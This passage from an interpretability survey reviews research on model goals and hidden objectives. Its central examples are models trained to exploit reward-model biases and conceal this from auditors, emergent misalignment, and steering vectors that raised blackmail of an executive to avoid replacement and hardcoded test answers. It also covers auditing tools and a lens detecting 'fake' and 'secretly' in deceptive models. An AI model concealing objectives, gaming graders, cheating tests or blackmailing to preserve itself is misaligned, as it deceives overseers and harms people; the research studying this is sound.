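In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, they identified 59 that represent routes. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high activation on a square means a box there will go right. Preventing these 59 channels from carrying information from one move to the next lowered the success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Doing the same to a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. Editing the box channels redirected the agent 86.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the earlier probe had.

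Because the plan is visible in the channels, the researchers could work out from the weights how the network builds it. Some weights start a route at each box and each target. Others extend a route by a square or two in the same direction, or turn it when it can't go straight on. Walls produce negative activations, which the same weights spread back along a blocked route until the route disappears. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains.

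This explains how the agent can prefer short routes without measuring their length. Suppose a route grows by one square from each end at every tick. A five-square route starts with its two end squares active, has four after one tick and is complete after two. A nine-square route takes four ticks. By then the shorter route has usually taken over the square where the box is. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

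Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers extend the agent's abilities. They multiplied by 1.4 the weights that lengthen routes, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained from different random weights. This is one of the most complete explanations of a network of this size, but 21 channels still have no label.

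Taufeeque and colleagues go further and argue that the activations in the route channels work as values, which estimate how good each push would be. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue a goal of its own through internal reasoning. The evidence for plans is much stronger than the evidence for values. In 2024, several of the same researchers looked for a representation of how good each plan was and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare complete plans before choosing one. The newer results do show routes competing, but the competition is partly a race, which the first complete route tends to win. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every move, but the activations do not reflect this penalty.

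### Looking ahead in chess

The Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a transformer with 109 million, taken from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program searches through possible moves, but the researchers studied only the network, which chooses a move after processing the board once. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

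In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should rely on its activations for h4 when choosing the knight move, even though no piece is about to move there. To test this, the researchers replaced the activations for one square at a time with ones from a slightly altered board. Replacing those for the square of the player's next move, like h4 here, had an effect that would lower the probability of the right answer from 50 to 13 per cent. Even the most important other square in each puzzle would lower it only to about 37 per cent on average, leaving out the square that differed between the two boards and the one the first piece moves to. A probe also predicted where the player's next move would land 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

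These experiments followed a single line of play, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it does this varies greatly with the position.

The network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles where an earlier layer had the right move but the final choice was wrong. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, and most of the solutions involved a sacrifice. The later layers increasingly favour safe play. Reducing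 the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice led it to solve 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000, the same change meant that it newly solved 519 puzzles and newly failed 129.

The network also has an output that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97 per cent of the failed puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Anyone who inferred the network's goal from the estimate would have wrongly predicted its move in those puzzles.

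### Which of these counts as a goal

The cheese channels in the maze network represent a target location, but not why the mouse goes there. The mouse reaches both the cheese and the corner in mazes it has never seen, which a fixed sequence of moves could not do. It may therefore have two simple goals, but researchers have mostly found how it represents the cheese's location.

A plan differs from a goal because an agent can change its plan while still trying to achieve the same thing. The Sokoban agent is the best candidate for having a goal because it does this. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed in 2024 that when they stopped imposing a bad route, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. Its routes also end at targets, so the network represents the outcome as well as the way there. By the definition used here, getting boxes onto targets is a goal of this agent, though a very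 narrow one. The goal probably depends on the weights that start routes at boxes and targets, since the activations hold only the plan for the current level.

The label has not yet been put to the kind of test that the mouse failed. Moving the cheese separated two possible destinations that had always coincided in training, whereas the interventions on the Sokoban agent changed its routes. In the version of the game that Taufeeque and colleagues used, every target is a pink square, so an agent whose goal was to push boxes onto anything pink would have passed all the same tests.

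## Hidden objectives and character traits in language models

The Sokoban agent's goal was easy to guess because the game has only one goal. A language model could be pursuing almost anything, and a model that had learned to hide its aim would not reveal it in conversation. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and tested whether four teams of auditors could work out what it was.

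### Training a model to exploit its grader

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores the first one's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's faults instead of giving good answers, and flattering the user is a familiar result. Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude Haiku the general aim of exploiting such faults. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in three stages with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

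1. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, according to a fictional Oxford study. In these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate and penalise health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.
2. They sampled several answers to each of many ordinary prompts, counted how many biases each answer exploited, and trained the model to favour the answers that exploited the most. (Marks and colleagues had used example answers and reinforcement learning at this stage.)
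3. An automated interviewer tried to make the model confess, and the researchers trained it to favour replies that gave nothing away.

The resulting model might remark, for no apparent reason, that July has 31.0 days. One of the invented biases is that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour, so keeping the objective secret is also a way of pursuing it.

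The researchers left five biases out of the second stage to check whether the model had learned more than a list of habits. The model still exploited these five more often after that stage than before it, and continued to do so after learning to conceal its objective. But when the researchers instead trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited the five biases less than it had after reading the documents, possibly because of errors in how they filtered the examples.

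Another test added a news article to the prompt describing a new preference, such as one for bullet points. If a model's objective is to get high scores, it should adopt the preference more readily when the article attributes it to reward models than when it attributes it to a mathematician or an academic reviewer. This difference grew by 11 percentage points over training in the original Haiku model. It grew only slightly in the Llama version, where the margins of error largely overlapped.

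### Four teams and a dictionary

Three of the teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it. It probably failed because it lacked the other teams' access, although four teams are too few to be sure. The successful teams had both sparse autoencoders and the training data, so the game also can't show how much each contributed. The training documents describe the biases in plain English, so anyone who searched for the right words would find them. Marks and colleagues had also trained their autoencoder on those documents, which may have made the relevant entries easier to find.

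The replication tested a dictionary without this advantage, which Goodfire had built for the ordinary Llama model. Sheshadri and colleagues looked at the 20 entries most active at the start of the model's answers. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimals, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the invented documents, so it linked the behaviour to the text that had led to it.

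The entry's label would not have helped much, however, because in the original Llama model the entry responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, including some about machine learning. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the entry would have helped a team that did not. They did not test whether suppressing the entry stopped the behaviour.

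Questioning the model was less productive. Marks and colleagues had some success with prompts that avoided the assistant's role, since the model had learned to withhold information only when answering as the assistant. When the model wrote the user's next message, 1.2 per cent of samples revealed something about reward model biases, compared with 11.4 per cent when it continued a third-person description of the assistant. In the replication, both rates were close to zero. *Split Personality Training* (2026) also questioned the replicated model about its answers and got no admissions.

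The method in *Diff Mining* (2026) worked better. It compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after training. It found tokens, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), related to at least a third of the 52 biases. "AI" was also among the top tokens, which hinted at what the biases had in common. To use this method, an outside auditor would need access to a copy of the model from before the training.

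### Audits by AI agents

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time, which lets researchers measure how much a tool helps. In July 2025 Anthropic published *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, in which an agent with interpretability tools solved the original game in 13 per cent of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on early ideas, and pooling the findings of many raised the rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to solving the game. The agent may do worse on unfamiliar models, because the researchers had also used this game while developing it.

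In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools for uncovering hidden behaviours in language models. They tested the tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 such behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model and usually had one further tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses about the behaviour was right.

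| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper writes varied passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Helper writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a standard set of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

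The helper is another language model. When the investigator used the same three techniques without it, the success rate was between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent, no better than with conversation alone.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts without them and 8 of 16 with them, because it could use entries about regulation to choose its questions. With each of two other helper techniques, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Steering the models towards honesty was harmful because they often claimed to have faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

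An investigator could miss a model's hidden behaviour even with an accurate clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The dictionary showed entries about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and did not find the cheating.

The results also depended heavily on how the model acquired its behaviour. Models trained on documents about their behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on example conversations. On the models with the strongest training against confession, tools that read or changed activations made the investigator slightly less successful on average. The hidden-objective model was also trained on documents, so it was probably a favourable case for these tools. A goal that arises by accident may not be described in the training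 data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the same concern, that a tool's benefit on implanted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally.

Auditors did well on an easier problem, detecting saboteurs that had no training in concealment. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones.

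### An objective or a rule about reward models

The successful auditors inferred an objective from documents about reward models, the model's knowledge of the biases, and behaviour that exploited them. Most of this evidence would also fit a less goal-like explanation. The model might have learned the rule "do whatever reward models rate highly, according to the documents", without representing a high score as an outcome to bring about. The model also exploited five biases left out of the second stage of training, which rules out a list of separate habits, but a model following this rule would exploit them too.

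A better test would change what earns a high score and check whether the model's behaviour changes with it. For example, researchers could tell the model that a new reward model dislikes chocolate in recipes. A model whose goal is a high score should then leave the chocolate out, while one that follows the documents should keep adding it. The check with news articles comes closest to this test, and it gives moderate evidence that the Haiku model has such a goal and very little that the Llama model does.

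Suppressing the dictionary entry shared by many of the Llama model's biases could help show what produces them. If the behaviours involving decimals, films and chocolate all disappeared, they would have a common cause. That cause could still be the model's concept of what a reward model prefers, rather than a goal of satisfying those preferences. The Haiku model is a reasonable candidate for having a goal under the definition used here, but almost all the evidence is behavioural.

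### Bad advice and a "toxic persona"

Training can also change a model's behaviour far more broadly than its developers intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, with no malicious text to imitate, so the training probably strengthened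 something already in the model.

The researchers used a dictionary of 2.1 million entries and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They steered GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10 per cent incoherent. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" entry. Several others concerned sarcasm.

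Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it reduced misbehaviour in the models trained on bad examples. In the main comparison, the rise in the direction's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The direction became clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even though the models still gave no misaligned answers in the standard test. Misaligned answers appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad.

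The "toxic persona" label explains only part of the behaviour. Steering with that direction led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm entry did increase factual errors. None of the ten entries matched the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the trained models. The misalignment was also easy to reverse, at least after training on insecure code. After 35 further training steps of four examples each, misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent when the examples were secure code and 0.5 per cent when they were good health advice.

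This is one of the better results for sparse autoencoders. Wang and colleagues say theirs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did, whereas DeepMind's detectors for harmful requests had performed worse with one. But the task suited the method and was easier than discovering an unknown fault would be, because the researchers already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it at will and had a copy of the model from before the training.

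### Computing a trait

The same year, in *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a simpler method that needs only a plain-language description of a trait. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an automated procedure uses the description to produce two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that does not. The persona vector is the average activation for the first group minus the average for the second. Researchers can use it to steer a model towards or away from the trait, or to monitor how strongly the trait is present.

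The vector also reflects anything else that differs between the two groups, such as length if the sycophantic responses are longer. Marks and Tegmark's truth direction, which came from the same subtraction, has the same problem. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a study of how models express emotion, reduces it by using input texts that contain no emotion words.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied a similar method to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, without naming the emotion. They then averaged the model's activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed directions along which activations varied widely in emotionally neutral dialogues.

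The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became much more active in the later layers.

### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues then added or subtracted the vectors, at 5 per cent of the typical size of the activations, to test whether they affect what the model does. In one scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. In another, it has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It can pass the tests with a shortcut formula that works on the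 test lists but not on all lists.

| Change to the activations | Blackmail | Cheating on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Add "calm" or subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

The blackmail tests used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. The figures therefore show the effect the vectors can have on behaviour, but not how often the released version would blackmail someone.

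The interventions had side effects. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher. When a user believed their paintings predicted the future, the model with "loving" added called this a profound gift. So a developer who added "calm" to prevent blackmail might also make the model worse at disagreeing with people.

Adding more of a vector did not always increase the same behaviour. A little of the anger vector increased blackmail, but a lot of it led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. Adding the "desperate" vector also increased cheating without clear signs of desperation in the model's writing, so someone who read only the text could miss the cause.

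### Traits and outcomes

A direction for a trait may predict how a model behaves in many contexts without specifying anything the model is trying to bring about. Knowing that a person is desperate, for example, doesn't tell us whether they want to keep a job or leave it. The results for Sonnet 4.5 fit this objection well. The same desperation vector increased blackmail when the model faced replacement and cheating when it faced an impossible test. In both cases, the vector changed what the model would do to achieve an aim that came from the scenario.

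Traits can affect decisions as well as style. The vector more than tripled how often the model decided to blackmail someone, which may matter to a safety team as much as a goal would. But traits and goals lead to different predictions. A model with a goal should look for another route to the same outcome if one is blocked. A trait alone gives no reason to expect this, and strong anger even made the model worse at achieving its aims.

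Another experiment on Sonnet 4.5 tested something closer to desire. The model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words describing an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, that means the model would pick an activity about 77 per cent of the time instead of half the time. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points. These vectors seem to make any option more or less attractive, so the model must represent the outcome itself elsewhere. A model that prefers an outcome may also make no extra effort to achieve it, as Zhou and Ackerman found with prizes.

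### The network and its characters

If traits and goals depend so much on the situation, perhaps they belong to a character the network is playing. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the network to an author and the AI assistant to a character in its novel. An author can write a murderer's plans convincingly without wanting anyone dead. Murray Shanahan and others similarly argue that a language model is best understood as playing roles.

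The emotion vectors provide some support for this. They are active for the emotions of the user and fictional characters as well as the assistant's, and the researchers found neither a separate set for the assistant nor a lasting emotional state. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and a probe trained to detect a character's underlying mood did not produce recognisable results on ordinary text. The preferences that Gilg and colleagues decoded from Gemma also changed when it played an evil character. In *AuditBench*, the hidden behaviours belong to a named character, since the researchers tell each model that it is PRISM-4 from a fictional company, Nexus Research.

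Sofroniew and colleagues reject the conclusion that these states are unimportant, because the network does its work by playing the assistant, so whatever drives the assistant drives what the network does. This is a good answer for anyone who wants to predict the assistant's behaviour, but it doesn't show that a finding about the assistant will hold for other characters, which users can bring out. For example, the toxic persona entry in GPT-4o is strongly active on prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards by giving it a new persona. A goal that disappears when the character changes steers behaviour in fewer circumstances than a goal of the network would.

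The hidden-objective model does not fully fit either view. If only the assistant character were hiding the objective, the network should reveal it when writing someone else's words, and in the original experiment it sometimes did. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model not to confess, using only the assistant's replies, but this training also stopped it from revealing the objective when it wrote the user's messages or described the assistant from outside.

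## What a model can put into words and what it cannot

The hidden-objective model could describe its aim but had learned not to. A model may be unable to put other internal states into words at all. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) proposed a way to distinguish these two kinds of state. The method is to look for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word at some later point, whether or not it ever does. In experiments, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, these activations carried much of the model's silent reasoning, although they made up a small share of its activity.

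### From an activation to a list of words

The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the middle of the network would affect the model's later output.

1. Run the model on a text and choose a layer ℓ and a token position. Calculate how a tiny change to each entry of the activation *h* there would change each entry of the final-layer vectors, at that position and all later ones. This table of rates of change is a Jacobian.
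2. Average the tables over token positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix, *J*, for each layer.
3. To read a new activation, multiply it by *J* and apply the model's own last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

Norm rescales the vector, *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The matrix *J* stands in for all the layers the activation would otherwise have passed through. Sorting the probabilities gives a ranked list of words or pieces of words.

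The averaging matters because, in any one text, an activation mostly promotes whatever word suits that text. Suppose a model has worked out that a passage concerns a spider. With invented numbers, strengthening its representation of the spider might change the scores of three words as follows:

| What the text asks for | "spider" | "eight" | "silk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of legs | +1 | +3 | 0 |
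| What the web consists of | +1 | 0 | +3 |
| The name of the animal | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +2 | +1 | +1 |

In the first two texts, the largest effect is on the answer. The answers differ from text to text, so they partly average out, leaving "spider" at the top.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and applies the last step directly to activations from the middle of the network. It works fairly well in late layers but produces mostly noise in earlier ones. Another method, the tuned lens, trains a map at each layer to predict the model's final output, so it tends to list the answer early and miss the steps towards it. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens found those steps most reliably.

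### The J-space

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, which the lens uses to score that token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough token directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the J-space to sparse sums, which combine only a few token directions, usually no more than 25, each with a positive weight. An activation's J-space component is the closest such sum, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space. This decomposition resembles a sparse autoencoder's, except that each direction gets its label from the model's vocabulary instead of from someone reading examples.

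At a typical position, about 25 word directions are active above chance, and together they account for less than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. The number of separate ideas is smaller, because many active directions can belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the lens's top 25 at any moment, counting every layer, and only one or two at a single layer. When the list had a single theme, such as animals, nearly all 80 words appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached.

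The lens gives meaningful lists from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers. Before that it gives mostly noise, and afterwards it mainly predicts the next token.

### Report and deliberate control

In one experiment, the model silently chose a sport and then named it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was high on the lens's list. The researchers swapped the amounts of activation along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, leaving everything perpendicular to them unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby".

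This result follows partly from the lens's design, which is to find directions that affect words. The researchers therefore also built a vector for each concept without the lens, by taking the average activation when a prompt asked about that concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. Only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of these vectors lay in the J-space. Swapping that small part brought the new answer into the model's top five 59 per cent of the time, while swapping the remainder at the same strength did so 5 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainder had no effect when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space. A component's share of the variance is evidently a poor guide to how much it affects what the model reports.

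The model can also hold one thing in the J-space while writing about another. The researchers asked it to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. As it copied the word "crookedly", the lens listed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the text.

This control is less deliberate than it looks. For arithmetic problems and for concepts such as citrus fruits, the target appeared in the J-space almost as often when the prompt only mentioned it as when the prompt told the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the target made little difference. The target appeared much less often when the prompt called it irrelevant, which is better evidence of control.

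Telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python moved "python" up the lens's list. But a probe for real Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly responded. The instruction changed the words the model was ready to produce about the code without changing how it represented the code outside the J-space.

### Silent reasoning and reuse

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider without naming it. The lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

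The model seems to use the animal to work out the answer. Swapping the animal took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth. If the "spider" direction just contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers again checked whether the J-space was special, this time using probes for the unspoken step on 90 prompts. Swapping the J-space part of a probe's direction changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases, although that part held only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping the rest of the direction did so in 28 per cent of cases, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers kept the relevant J-space contents fixed.

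The model can also use one representation in the J-space for several purposes. Making the same swap of "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The network's weights suit this reuse, since the small networks that process each token amplify word directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions.

But France is a favourable example. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps put the right new answer first, and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries and none of 48 for numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that do not match those for number words.

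Gurnee and colleagues also tested the link between speech and silent reasoning by training Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to. They then gave it cases in which an AI agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report without asking for any reflection. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the bug as real and 0 means admitting the invention. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22 but did not affect the original model. The training had therefore changed the model's behaviour even without a request to reflect, mostly through these directions.

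### What the model does without the J-space

Some behaviour does not depend on the J-space even when the relevant word is in it. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" there. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the lens's lists about equally often in every task, so finding a word there does not show that the model is using it.

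A broader experiment removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a passage. Its scores for translation, summarising, decoding simple ciphers and writing sonnets fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

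It is hard to say in general which tasks need the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists simple factual recall among the tasks that do not involve it. Yet scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, also fell below Haiku's. Multiple-choice questions include the right answer, so recognising an answer may need the J-space less than producing one.

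The researchers admit that they cannot predict whether a new task will need the J-space. They suggest that "automatic" could mean "independent of the J-space". Automatic processing would then bypass the J-space by definition, and the informative result would be the list of tasks that bypass it.

### What lies outside

More than 90 per cent of the variance in the activations lies outside the J-space, but that variance can include information that the model uses and can report when asked. The clearest example is the number of characters in a line of text, which earlier work had found along a curve in the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage, its line breaks came at about the right width, but the lens listed almost no numbers. Changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties along the word directions did not move the breaks. When the model was asked for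 the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same change turned its answer from 46 into 65. The model used the count in both cases, but converted it into a reportable form only when the task required it.

Other information outside the J-space is less likely to enter it. Gurnee and colleagues compared the word directions with the entries of sparse autoencoders. At most about 15 per cent of the entries, excluding those that only promote the next token, were closely aligned with a few word directions. Most of the others concerned low-level details, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation or the variable in a loop that counts down. People can describe these details, as the entries' labels show. They are unverbalizable only in the sense that the network represents them in a form that does not readily lead to a matching word.

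Part of the model's arithmetic also seems to happen outside the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order. Swapping 21 for another number changed the answer accordingly, but swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so it seems that only the result of the first addition enters the J-space. Many crude rules working together, as in Llama3-8B, could produce such a result without any step that the model could report. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) cites earlier Anthropic work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it did so.

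People can describe the processing in all of these examples. The parts of activations that even large dictionaries fail to reconstruct are better candidates for processing that people cannot describe, but the Jacobian lens reveals little about them. The experiments do not show how much of the activity outside the J-space is information the model could report if asked, how much is detail that only a researcher would describe, and how much is computation with no short description.

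### Two models trained to misbehave

The researchers applied the lens to the hidden-objective model at the start of its answers. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even when the prompt was an unrelated question such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared when they applied the lens to a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens found neither in the hidden-objective model.

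The other model came from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who had trained it on documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then on programming tasks by reinforcement learning. It learned to cheat often and also began to misbehave in other ways. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and made its answers start with "I". At that word, the lens often listed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and similar words, which it almost never listed for a comparison model.

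They interpret these words as a sign of deceptive intent. But the words were already common after the model was trained on the documents, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they may partly reflect the documents. Similarly, "reward" and "bias" name the subject of the hidden-objective model's training documents, so they do not show whether it has a goal or only follows a rule.

An auditor could still use the lens to notice that something unusual had happened in training. But the auditor would have to pick out the important words from ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat". These researchers already knew what the models had learned, so they could count the relevant words.

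An intervention on Sonnet 4.5, which nobody had trained to misbehave, gives stronger evidence that such words can affect behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the directions for these words and related ones were removed, the model wrote that it was being tested 3 per cent of the time, down from 71 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Suspecting a test was therefore one reason the model behaved well, but not the main one, since it still refused in more than 90 per cent of runs.

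### Limits of the lens

The lens can list only single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token for Claude, so it appears as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Some concepts may have no suitable token. The researchers tried to solve this with a template lens, which builds a direction for a longer word from activations recorded just before the word would appear. It handles longer words much better, but like the tuned lens it sometimes lists the answer too early.

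A list of words also leaves out how the words relate to each other, so it identifies concepts but not propositions. A log of J-space words would therefore fall far short of Chalmers's thought logging.

The noise in the first third of the layers could mean that they contain nothing the model could report, or that the lens fails there. In one experiment that didn't use the lens, researchers blended the input vectors for two countries in different proportions and put the blend into a sentence. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, they switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. So something does change where the J-space begins, but the early layers could still contain reportable information in a form that the lens misses.

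In October 2026 Anthropic announced an improved version, the J++ lens, from its fellowship programme. The original average includes some token positions whose Jacobians are very noisy. The new method groups similar activations at each layer, computes a Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. It also calculates the Jacobians differently and filters out spurious words. It found intermediate steps more reliably in the developers' tests, but they describe the work as preliminary. It still produces a list of tokens, so it does not show how the words fit together.

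### Comparison with the human brain

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a workspace from a theory of consciousness that goes back to Bernard Baars. In this theory, specialised systems in the brain work in parallel outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. The researchers claim that the J-space has a similar function, but take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

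Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark. They think that being conscious of something is simply having it enter the workspace, so for them the results bear directly on whether machines can be conscious. Someone who thinks that experience requires more can accept all the experiments without drawing that conclusion.

The two neuroscientists also stress the differences between the brain and the model. Loops in the brain keep the contents of its workspace active, while a transformer passes information forwards through its layers once per token. The model has no body, and its conversations leave no lasting change in its weights. They proposed further tests, including one with word sequences in which the first word determines the last. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other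 words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent.

Dehaene and Naccache include self-monitoring among their requirements for machine consciousness. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about something, the lens listed "damn" in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent for the same model before it had been trained as an assistant. Dehaene and Naccache see a resemblance to human error monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious, because the instruction itself might have produced the word even if the model had not registered a failure.

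The main experiments used Anthropic's own models, whose weights are not public, so outside checks are important. Anthropic invited several experts to comment and published their responses in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Neel Nanda's contribution includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Anthropic has also released its code, so other researchers can repeat the experiments on open models.

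### Translating activations into sentences

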